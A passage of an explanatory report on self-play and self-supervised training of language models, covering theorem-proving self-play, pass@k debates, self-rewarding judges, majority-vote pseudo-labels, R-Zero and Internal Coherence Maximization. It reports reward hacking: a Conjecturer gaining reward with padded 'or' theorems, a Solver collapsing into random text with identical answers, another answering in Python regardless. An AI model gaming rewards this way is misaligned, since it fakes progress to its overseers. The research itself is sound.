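Bailey and colleagues ran the same system without the Guide to see what it contributed. The Conjecturer began to produce theorems whose conclusions were long strings of alternatives joined by "or". More than 80% of its theorems eventually took this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the targets' length. Proving "A or B or C" requires proving only one of the three, so such a theorem can be hard to read and still be provable. These theorems earned the Conjecturer rewards without bringing the Solver closer to the target.

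Lean could not have prevented this, because the theorems were well formed and the proofs were valid. The version without the Guide produced more provable theorems, but the Solver proved fewer of the targets.

Other changes caused different failures. When the Conjecturer did not see the unsolved targets and had no Guide, the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. When the team stopped training the Conjecturer, the Solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the Conjecturer could write, although the system still beat ordinary reinforcement learning. AlphaProof used a fixed problem-setter of this sort during the Olympiad. Under one popular training rule, the Solver's answers became nearly identical from one attempt to the next, so it proved most theorems either every time or never. The Conjecturer earned no reward for either kind of theorem and stopped learning.

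### What the extra training achieved

The targets were 3,323 Lean problems, mostly automatic translations of human-written problems from grade school to undergraduate level. Before training, Bailey and colleagues removed problems that other provers solved easily or could disprove, and those that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini classified as impossible.

They measured the share of targets that the Solver had proved at least once and fitted a curve to its growth:

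*R*_C = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

*C* is the number of answers generated so far, *R*₀ is the starting share, and *C*_mid and *B* set when and how steeply the curve rises. *A* is the ceiling that the curve approaches as *C* grows. The fitted ceiling was 7% higher for Self-Guided Self-Play than for the best ordinary reinforcement learning. The Guide accounted for little of this gain, since the ceiling was 67.1% with it and 65.5% without it. The team advises caution about differences below 1.1%. The ceilings are projections, but the full system was also ahead throughout the measured results.

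After generating 4 million answers, ordinary reinforcement learning had not proved 1,346 of the target problems. Self-Guided Self-Play proved almost 10% of these, but it generated 8 million answers. This makes the comparison uneven, though it made progress on these problems from the start of its run.

After generating 6.3 million answers, the 7-billion-parameter model had also proved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model of the same family almost a hundred times its size, proved with four attempts at each. The small model had practised on these very problems, generating an average of about 1,900 answers per target, and a target counted as solved if any attempt had ever succeeded. The large model had no such practice, so the comparison doesn't show that the small model is better at mathematics in general. It does show that computing time can substitute for size on a fixed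 set of problems that a program can check.

The Solver's reward used no human proofs or answers, but people had written most of the original problems, and human judgement shaped the Guide. During a long trial run, the team read the generated theorems, looked for flaws, and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise them. It also trained the Guide on 2,048 examples from another OpenAI model so that the Guide would format its scores correctly. The Guide therefore protects against failures that people had already noticed, and others might appear in a longer run.

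### New ability or better reliability?

A model that gets better at a test may have learned something new, or it may only have become more consistent at what it could already do. The latter is called elicitation. To tell the two apart, researchers use pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is

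1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a *p* = 0.01 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will usually fail on a single attempt but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. If training adds new ability, the trained model should stay ahead of the original even when both get hundreds of attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, rose. On one maths test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at *k* = 128. In one training run, the score on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

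A simple case shows how both can happen. Suppose a model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 1%. Training raises its success rate on A to 90%, but the model stops trying the unusual approach that sometimes solved B. Its average score on one attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%, while its pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

A model could also raise its pass@*k* by reaching the right number through faulty reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 grade-school problems that the original model rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24. They also found that the original model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though they tested this on only two problems. Training a model on solutions from a stronger one did raise pass@*k* at every *k*.

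Several recent experiments support their conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school maths problems that a small model failed before training and solved afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) attributes most of the gains across 20 published models to finishing within the length limit and answering more reliably. The trained models rarely solved a problem that their original versions had failed eight times.

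Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let an untrained model write solutions to 120 AIME problems but substituted the trained model's next word wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", as the trained one does, recovered 35%. Most of the trained model's skill was evidently already present in the untrained model. But the untrained model did not make those few choices correctly on its own, and doing so is part of being able to solve a problem.

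### Replies from longer and different training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on maths, code, science, puzzles and instruction following. The model's scores rose by 14.7 points in maths and 54.8 in logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format, and the model made little progress on some of the harder ones. The team did not compare pass@*k* before and after training, so these gains don't settle the dispute.

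*Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked pass@1024 while training a model with a trillion parameters. It rose early in training and then levelled off, while the score on a single attempt kept climbing. This suggests that training first widened the range of problems the model could solve and then made it more reliable within that range. The paper describes the early gains as unlocking patterns that were "dormant during pretraining", which is close to describing them as elicitation.

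Stronger evidence of new ability comes from narrower tasks. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used artificial problems whose elementary solution is longer than the model is allowed to write. At the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. *AuXSpec* (November 2026) trained a model to write formal descriptions of what a program should do. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for the version it started from. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting version didn't, and missed one that the starting version solved. The gap narrowed as the number of attempts grew, but it was still large at 256.

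These findings may be compatible, because a model can solve a new kind of problem by becoming more reliable at steps it already knows. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this kind of argument. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It will complete about one solution in a million, so 1,024 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 90%, it will complete 12% of its solutions and have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts.

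Training still needs some successes to start from. In *Primitives and Paths* (2026), reinforcement learning improved only models that could already reach some complete solutions, and knowing the individual steps was not enough. After the experimenters taught a model to combine steps, reinforcement learning produced large gains. *Select and Improve* (2026) likewise found that a model taught two strategies learned which one to use, while models taught only one had no better strategy to switch to.

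A stronger model can provide the missing successes. In each round, Cai and colleagues gave their models worked solutions to 20 problems at the edge of the models' ability, then applied reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. This method cannot improve the best model in the world, which has no stronger teacher. A problem-setter that improves along with the solver is attractive for that reason.

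The evidence suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning on school and contest mathematics mainly elicits abilities the model already has, at least for the small and medium-sized models in most of these experiments. Reinforcement learning can add practical ability when a model already has the component skills and sometimes combines them successfully. Even if the original model gives a correct answer some probability, that doesn't by itself limit what training can add. AlphaGo Zero's random network also gave some probability to every move in a brilliant game before it had learned how to play.

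The distinction also matters less when a verifier is available during use. A model that finds a valid proof once in 256 attempts is useful, because Lean can pick out that proof. If the only check is comparison with a stored answer, nobody can pick out the correct attempt at a question whose answer is unknown.

### Where verifiers exist and what they miss

Formal proofs, computer programs and puzzles with exact rules have the best verifiers. Developers also use simulators, stored answers to maths and science questions, and simple checks on whether a response follows instructions. The last two columns of the table show where the two claims may not hold.

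| Task | What the verifier checks | Where the right answer comes from | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether each step is valid | The rules of logic | Whether the theorem means what people intended, or is worth proving |
| Predicting a program's output | Whether the prediction matches | Running the program | Whether the program does anything useful |
| Writing code | Whether the code passes tests | Usually tests that came with the problem | Faults that the tests don't cover |
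| Maths and science questions | Whether the final answer matches | Usually a human solution | Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Logic puzzles | Whether the solution obeys the rules | The rules of the puzzle | Little within the puzzle itself |
| Following instructions | Countable features, such as three paragraphs | The instruction | Whether the writing is any good |

Stored answers are the main obstacle to the training claim. Of the roughly 136,000 problems that Liu and colleagues used, 40,000 were competition maths problems and 25,000 were science questions whose solutions came from existing texts. To remove unreliable science questions, the team kept only those where GPT-4o judged that the text agreed with an answer from DeepSeek-R1. This makes the stored answers more trustworthy, but it also removes questions where DeepSeek-R1's answer was right and the text's was wrong,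 which are the cases where a model might do better than its sources.

Even a perfect check on the final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a model's written reasoning points clearly to its answer and whether the answer depends on that reasoning. Rewarding correct answers was not enough to ensure either. This matters when people want to learn from a solution, or check one that no verifier covers. Zhao and colleagues noticed that their Llama model occasionally wrote alarming passages in its reasoning, which its reward did not discourage.

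Formal proofs have a different weak point, because Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement it was given but not that the statement faithfully translates the original problem. Translating the Olympiad problems by hand and filtering the 3,323 targets both guarded against mistranslation.

Extending self-play beyond formal mathematics is harder because the problem-setter must also produce a way to check the answers. For a coding problem, it would have to write the tests, and for a robot's task, a simulator and a reward. Bailey and colleagues suggest that perfect checks may not be necessary, since people learn from problems they set themselves even though they judge their own answers imperfectly. Their experiment offers only limited support for this, because Lean still checked every proof.

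## Can a model be its own judge?

Most language tasks have no proof checker or test program. If people don't judge the answers, a language model must, possibly the same one that wrote them.

A model might be able to judge its own answers because checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding one. Finding a number *x* for which *x*³ + *x* = 10 takes some searching, but you can quickly check that *x* = 2 works. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. Where the gap is wide, a model that usually fails at a problem may still identify its occasional correct answers and learn from them.

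A model that judges its own answers may repeat the mistakes it made when producing them. If it has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will give that answer and then approve it, and training on the approval will make the mistake more frequent. A proof checker such as Lean, by contrast, would reject a false proof however plausible it seemed to the model. A model's own judgement can only help with errors that it can notice or doesn't make every time.

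### Ratings from a judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had a language model rate its own answers, then trained it to favour those it rated highest over those it rated lowest. They argued that human performance may limit a reward model trained on human preferences, and that such a reward model cannot improve while the language model trains because developers keep it fixed. After three rounds of this training, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters outranked Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another language model compares answers. The model also became better at rating answers.

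In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) also did away with human-written instructions. Their 3-billion-parameter model writes instructions as the Challenger and carries them out as the Solver. A reward model scores the results, and training pushes the Solver to raise the score and the Challenger to lower it. Some runs degenerated. With one reward model, for instance, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not code was useful.

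A fixed copy of the original model rated each exchange from 0 to 7, with one point for each of seven criteria, such as whether the instruction was clear and whether the user would understand the response. Both players received the rating as part of their reward, so the Challenger no longer gained from writing nonsense.

The trained model beat the original in 40.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. That is an improvement, because ties are common and the original would beat itself only a third of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions did about as well, at 40.9%. Further training of that second model through self-play raised its win rate to 43.1% with the ratings and lowered it to 40.0% without them. The largest gains were on open-ended conversation, but results on one set of typical chatbot requests got worse.

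The self-ratings only supplemented the main reward, which came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that another team had built from preference data curated jointly by people and AI systems. "Data-free" in the title refers to the instructions, but the model still learned indirectly from human preferences. Kuba and colleagues accept that the reward model's judgement limits what the method can achieve.

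*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tries to lift this limit by training the Judge along with the Challenger and the Solver. Training a Judge on its own scores would reinforce its biases, so *J-Zero* uses pairs of answers in which the better one is predictable from how the models produced them. Some pairs contain one answer from the Solver and one from the Challenger. The Solver's should be better, because the Challenger has had no practice at answering. In other pairs, the Challenger splits a task into parts, the Solver does each part, and the Challenger assembles the results. The assembled answer should beat one that the Solver writes in one attempt.

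With a Judge that learns, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on open-ended tests rose from 9.6 to 20.8 over ten rounds and was still rising when training ended. With a fixed Judge, the score rose about as fast for three rounds, then levelled off and ended at 16.4. On tests with definite answers, the average rose from 44.9 to 54.4 with the learning Judge and to 52.7 with the fixed one. A Judge that learns seems to postpone the plateau, but training with a fixed Judge still produced more than half of the gain on both kinds of test.

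The predicted orderings were not always right. Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, to compare the answers in each pair. The Solver's answer beat the Challenger's 87.9% of the time in the first round, but this later fell to about 66%. The assembled answer won only 21.1% of its comparisons in the first round and did not win more than half until the fourth, so most of the labels in that set were probably wrong for the first three rounds. The Judge also began as a Skywork reward model, so the "zero data" in the subtitle does not count the human preferences that model was trained on.

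### Majority votes

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model without a reward model. The model wrote 32 solutions to each maths problem, and the most common final answer became a pseudo-label, meaning that it was treated as correct during training. Solutions that reached this answer earned a reward of 1, and the others earned 0.

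Voting cancels random errors, but all 32 votes come from one model, so they can share the same errors. Suppose the model answers problem A correctly 60% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 20% of the time. On problem B, these figures are reversed. The vote will almost always be right on A and wrong on B. If training then makes the model always give the winning answer, its average score on a single attempt rises from 40% to 50%, but it gets B wrong every time. Unless practice on some problems helps with others, the model can't end up more accurate than its original vote.

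The early results were still impressive. The team trained the model on three sets of problems and tested it on three others, and at its best, the model's average score was roughly double what it had been before training. With two of the training sets, the method matched reinforcement learning that used the true answers. With the third, DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it reached 75% of the score that training with the true answers eventually achieved.

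After about 400 to 600 steps of training on DAPO, test scores fell sharply just as the reward shot up. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer, whatever the problem. This gets the highest possible reward, since 32 identical answers always agree with the majority. The same thing happened on one of the easier sets with longer training.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse. The first was to stop training before it happened, using a small set of problems with known answers to choose when. This works well but relies on human answers to decide when training ends. The second was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which the team identified without known answers by choosing those with the most lopsided votes. The third was to take all the labels from the untrained model's votes and keep them fixed. These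 labels did about as well as labels that the model kept updating, which suggests that most of the benefit was already present in the untrained model's votes.

### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, combined voting with self-play, so that the model needs neither answers nor problems from people. Two copies of a pretrained model become a Challenger, which writes maths questions, and a Solver, which answers each question ten times. If *p̂* is the share of the ten that give the most common answer, the Challenger's reward is

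1 − 2|*p̂* − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. A question on which five of the ten agree earns the full reward of 1, and one on which nine agree earns 0.2. The Solver then trains on questions where between three and seven answers agree, with the most common answer as the pseudo-label.

This reward makes the Solver's majority vote less reliable, because the Challenger earns the most for questions that split the Solver's answers evenly, and an evenly split vote is less likely to be right than a lopsided one. Absolute Zero avoided this problem because Python supplied the correct output regardless of the solver's answers. In R-Zero, 79% of the pseudo-labels were correct in the first round, and VentureBeat reports that the share fell as the questions became harder.

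The average maths scores rose quickly and then slipped:

| Model size | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| 4 billion | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. The largest model was the last to decline, and all three stayed well above where they started, so "collapse", Huang and colleagues' word, is a little strong. When Chu and colleagues ran R-Zero for comparison, it peaked earlier, after two rounds.

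R-Zero also did better than Absolute Zero on maths tests, by 3.5 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.0 with an 8-billion one, perhaps because it practised on maths while Absolute Zero practised on code. R-Zero's own gains were smaller with two models descended from Llama, at 2.7 and 2.1 points. According to the project page for *R-Zero*, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 5.5 points in total, but it could gain 2.7 of these by practising on questions from an untrained Challenger, so only part of the improvement came from the contest between the two copies.

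### What a little human data changes

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, measured the variety of the questions R-Zero's Challenger wrote by counting distinct two-word sequences. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps of training. It recovered later, but only because the questions became extremely long, and longer text contains more distinct word pairs. The added length also made the questions harder to answer without making the reasoning any deeper. The Conjecturer in Bailey and colleagues' theorem-proving system drifted similarly without a Guide.

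R-Few gives the model a small sample of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The Challenger gets up to five of these examples each time it writes a question. The Solver trains on a mix of human and Challenger-written questions, limited to those of medium difficulty.

The length and variety of the questions then stayed stable. Across nine tests of maths and general knowledge, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 49.9 before training and 53.7 with R-Zero. R-Few raised the average to 55.1 with 1% of the human examples and 56.7 with 5%, slightly above the 56.0 of General-Reasoner, a model trained on the whole collection. A 4-billion-parameter model improved less, from 48.2 with R-Zero to 50.7 with 5% of the examples, and remained well below General-Reasoner's 54.3.

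Besides adding human examples to R-Zero, R-Few gives the Challenger a short warm-up and chooses the Solver's questions differently. Removing either of these two changes lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average in maths from 71.0 to 69.1. Yu and colleagues did not test them without the human examples, so it isn't clear how much the examples contributed on their own. The examples count as supervision, since the Solver earns reward on human questions as well as on the Challenger's. But 5% of WebInstruct is only about 11,600 questions, so a developer willing to slightly weaken the claim of training without human supervision may be able to avoid much of the drift.

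### Coherence among labels

Majority voting needs questions with short final answers that a program can compare. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which also covers matters of judgement, such as which of two responses is more helpful. ICM looks for a set of labels that make sense together according to a pretrained model, then trains that model on them.

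Let *D* be a set of examples *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ. ICM gives the set a score

*U*(*D*) = *α* · *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

*P*(*D*) measures mutual predictability. To compute it, the program hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other examples with their labels, and records the probability the model gives the hidden label. *P*(*D*) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions between labels. The constant *α*, usually between 20 and 50, weights predictability relative to consistency.

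Suppose there are four claims. If their labels follow a pattern the model recognises, such as "true" for correct sums and "false" for incorrect ones, the model might give each hidden label a probability of 0.9. Then *P* = 4 ln 0.9 ≈ −0.42, and with *α* = 50 and no contradictions, *U* ≈ −21. If the labels are arbitrary and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, *P* ≈ −2.77 and *U* ≈ −139. The search favours the first set of labels because its *U* is higher.

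Predictability alone is not enough, because labels are also easy to predict if they are all the same. The consistency rules are meant to prevent this, and they can be very simple. For example, two solutions to a maths problem cannot both be correct if their final answers differ, and response A cannot be better than response B while B is better than A. Without such a rule, ICM almost always gave every pair of responses the same label. On a test of common misconceptions, it seldom did this even without the rule, and removing the rule made little difference.

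Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up step by step:

1. It labels a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, favouring those that could contradict an existing label. It may also return to one that it has already labelled.
3. It gives the example whichever label the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways of relabelling the two examples and keeps the best if it raises the score.
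5. It compares the new score with the old one. If the change, Δ, is positive, it keeps the new labels. If not, it keeps them with probability exp(Δ/*T*).

*T* starts at 10 and gradually falls. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted when *T* is 10 and 14% when *T* is 1. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search recover from a poor start. Even when all eight initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

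Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three tasks with Llama models. On two of them, recognising common misconceptions and checking solutions to grade-school maths problems, ICM did as well as training on the correct labels. On the third, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, it did better than training on human labels. Each of those labels came from one person, whereas the correct answers in the test were the majority verdicts of four people. ICM may therefore have done better partly because it avoided the random errors of individual labellers.

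The model also learned more from ICM's labels than from correct labels that had been randomly flipped until they were only as accurate as ICM's. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own concept of the task.

### Guessing an author's gender

Wen and colleagues chose a task on which they expected the model to be far better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, it had to pick the one more likely to be the man's. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so the right answers did not depend on anyone's judgement of the text. ICM reached 80% accuracy, as high as training on the correct labels. Five people recruited through Upwork, a freelancing website, scored 60% on 100 test pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

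The gap is too large to be due to chance in which 100 pairs the annotators saw, since a sample of that size puts the human figure between about 50% and 70%. How the answers were counted could matter more. The annotators scored 53.8% on another 48 pairs, which corresponds to 129 correct out of 240 individual answers, so the human scores are probably averages over the five people. If each person is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote would be right 68% of the time, still well short of 80%.

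Five annotators cannot establish how well people can do this task. They were native speakers with plenty of experience in reading and writing, but Wen and colleagues mention no training in the task and no feedback on their answers. A linguist who studies authorship, or the same five people after seeing a few hundred examples with the answers, might do much better. The model had also been trained on far more blogs than any of them had read. The collection of posts dates from 2006, so the model's training text may have included some of them.

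The result meets the claim of training without human supervision, because ICM used no human labels. It supports the claim of superhuman performance only in comparison with five untrained freelancers. It is still useful evidence that human labels can limit a model's performance, because giving the model the annotators' labels as examples failed to elicit an ability it clearly had.

### Training an assistant

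Wen and colleagues then used ICM in place of human preferences to train a chat assistant. They took nearly 400,000 examples from the data used to train Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, and ignored the human labels. They labelled 6,000 of the examples with ICM, trained a first reward model on those, used it to label the rest, and trained a final reward model on the full set. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on the human labels.

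The team trained an assistant with each reward model, and the assistant whose reward model used no human labels won 60% of their direct comparisons. The judge was the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which presumably learned from human preferences. Both assistants were much weaker than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had far more training and beat the human-supervised assistant 92% of the time. The experiment compares two sources of labels and doesn't test whether either assistant is better than a person. It supports the claim of training without human supervision better than most experiments do, because human preferences never entered the unsupervised assistant's reward.

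### Poems about the sun

To find where ICM fails, the team invented a person who likes only poems that mention the sun. They paired poems so that only one in each pair contained the word "sun", then asked the model which poem was better without telling it about this preference. ICM did no better than random guessing at picking the poem this person would like.

This was bound to happen, since nothing in the model's training connects a good poem with the sun. Wen and colleagues say that a concept must be "salient" to the model, meaning prominent enough in what it has learned for the search to settle on it. The example is artificial, but people's real wishes can be just as arbitrary. A company might want its assistant to avoid a competitor's name or keep its answers under 100 words. The model couldn't discover those preferences through coherence alone, so somebody has to specify them in the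 instructions or the labels.

### Three stress tests

A harder case arises when the model has learned the right concept but another concept is more prominent. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests leave out three difficulties that real tasks are likely to have, including this one. They built data sets with each difficulty and tried a range of methods on them.

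The team replaced ICM with a method that needs less compute. It labels examples repeatedly, each time showing the model its own previous labels. The two methods had been about equally accurate in an earlier comparison. Other methods used probes, which look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates a statement from its opposite. The team also tested easy-to-hard methods, which learn from correct labels on a simple task, such as saying which of two numbers is larger. The hope is that this learning carries over to a harder task.

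**Features more prominent than truth.** The model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a grade-school maths problem. When the question included a professor's preference for one solution, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most results by less than five points, and a different verb tense changed most by less than two. The professor's opinion seems to have been a more prominent feature in the model than punctuation or tense.

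The result was starker for political statements. Each statement had two unrelated labels, one for whether it was factually correct and one for whether it leaned left or right. Every method's labels matched leaning better than accuracy when the question was about leaning, as they should, but nearly every method's labels still did so when the question was about factual accuracy. A developer who had no correct labels would see confident, coherent answers that matched political leaning better than the accuracy they were meant to judge.

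Training data can be very unbalanced. Someone looking for malicious computer commands, for example, will have thousands of harmless examples and very few malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a harmless sequence of commands above a malicious one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. An easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use those examples, scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The effect of imbalance was less predictable in maths. Some probes did badly after training only on correct solutions, but did as well as usual, or better, after training only on incorrect ones.

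**Questions with no definite answer.** The team mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions, for example that the law should treat gun ownership as a basic liberty. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and middling scores to the opinions, which are neither true nor false. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated

relative confidence = ½Var(*G*) / [½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(*μ*_G − *μ*_P)²]

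Var(*G*) and Var(*P*) are the variances of the scores for maths and for politics, and *μ*_G and *μ*_P are their averages. Relative confidence is 100% if every political opinion gets the same score, equal to the average for maths. It is 50% if the two sets of scores are spread identically.

Some methods ranked a correct maths solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time. But no method that worked without correct labels for this task reached a relative confidence of 60%. Even at 60%, if the averages are equal, the scores for opinions vary two-thirds as much as those for maths. The methods scored many opinions as though they were plainly true or false. Canavan and colleagues concede that mixing maths with political opinions is unrealistic, and at least one method separated the statements by topic instead of by whether they were true.

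Combining methods helped somewhat. One combination trained a probe on unlabelled hard examples and labelled easy ones at the same time. Another pooled the labels from 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least some had found the right concept. Of all the methods, only some pooled probes produced labels that matched factual accuracy better than political leaning when the question was about accuracy. No combination was reliable across all three tests. The easy examples also need labels from humans or another source of right answers.

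These failures would be hard to detect in practice. The team could measure them because it had the correct labels, but people would mainly want such methods for tasks where nobody has correct labels.

### What elicitation can add

Training a model on its own judgements mostly draws out knowledge it already has. This improves performance when the model's knowledge is good but it uses that knowledge erratically, so the gain depends on what the model learned in pretraining. On the test of common misconceptions, ICM did moderately worse than training on correct labels with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but roughly matched it with a 70-billion-parameter one.

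Extra computation can help a model improve somewhat further. A model may be unable to solve a problem in one attempt but able to solve it in parts. If it learns from the assembled solution, it may later solve such problems directly. J-Zero's Judge learned from pairs of this kind, which became reliable only once the Solver could solve the parts. This method can help a model work out the consequences of what it already knows, but it can't supply facts that depend on new observations.

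Elicitation can help a model outperform the people who would otherwise label its data if pretraining has already made it more capable than they are, as with the blog posts. It cannot correct a mistake that the model makes consistently, because the wrong answer wins every vote and fits well with the other labels. It also cannot determine which patterns in the model's knowledge people care about. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to write the principles an assistant should follow and check that the model understands them.

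## How is a model compared with people?

Wen and colleagues' model guessed bloggers' gender with 80% accuracy, far better than five freelancers, but it might have lost to other people. For example, a model that answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly beats people who each score 70%, but loses to a specialist who scores 90%. It also loses to a committee of five of the 70% scorers, whose majority vote is right 84% of the time if their errors are independent. Even one of those five might beat it after an hour with a search engine.

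### Choosing the opponent

The people a model should be compared with depend on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital that wants a model to read X-rays needs to know how it compares with radiologists. Outperforming average adults would mean little, because they can't read X-rays. For Silver's aim of discovering new knowledge, even the best individual may be too low a standard. Scientists work in teams, with computers, libraries and months of time, and a model has to do better than those teams before it adds to what people would have found anyway.

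Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, define "human" in very different ways. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a game-playing system, describes the human references for three sets of games:

- For ARC-AGI-3, the organisers recruited 486 members of the public. Ten people tried each game for the first time, without instructions specific to it, and the organisers kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The standard for each level is a number of moves, taken from the players who completed it, so people who gave up don't lower it.
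- For GameWorld, two graduate students in computer science each attempted 170 tasks. One had never seen the games, and the other had studied the rules and practised the controls.
- For AI GameStore, 106 people recruited online each played ten games, with two minutes per game.

A model that reaches "human performance" has therefore matched a successful beginner in the first case, a student in the second and a hurried volunteer in the third.

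### Levels of performance

In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed a common vocabulary in *Levels of AGI*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of what people can do with their minds. The framework rates how well a system performs and, separately, how wide a range of tasks it covers. Its levels of performance are:

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Ordinary software, such as a calculator |
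| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the group. "Skilled" means that everyone in the group has the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with people who are fluent and literate in English. The framework placed AlphaGo at level 4 and AlphaZero at level 5. Its top level is stricter than this report's use of "superhuman", which allows any comparison group stated in the claim.

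*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes a way to measure general ability. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. People and AI systems would take the same tests of each faculty. The people would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and a system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of this sample that it outperforms.

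A profile of ten percentiles is more informative than one average, because a system can be at the 99th percentile for memory and the 20th for attention. But the percentiles compare the system with adults who have a secondary education. Most of them know little organic chemistry, so the 99th percentile of this sample might be below the 50th percentile of chemists. The proposal is useful for judging whether a system has the full range of ordinary human abilities, and less useful for judging whether it can outdo specialists.

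Burnell and colleagues stop at the 99th percentile partly because nobody can say how uncertain a sample's maximum is. For example, if researchers choose 100 people at random, the chance that none of them belongs to the top 1% of the population is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model could beat everyone in such a sample and still be worse than tens of millions of people. To support a claim about the best humans, researchers have to recruit them specifically, as DeepMind did with Lee Sedol.

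### Superhuman scores on SuperGLUE and SQuAD

A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the test that a model takes. Language research provides early examples of weak baselines. *SuperGLUE* (2019) introduced a set of English comprehension tasks on which models initially trailed people by nearly 20 points. Within a few years, the human baseline ranked eighth on its public leaderboard. SQuAD2.0's had fallen to 30th on a test where the task is to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage or recognise that the passage doesn't contain one.

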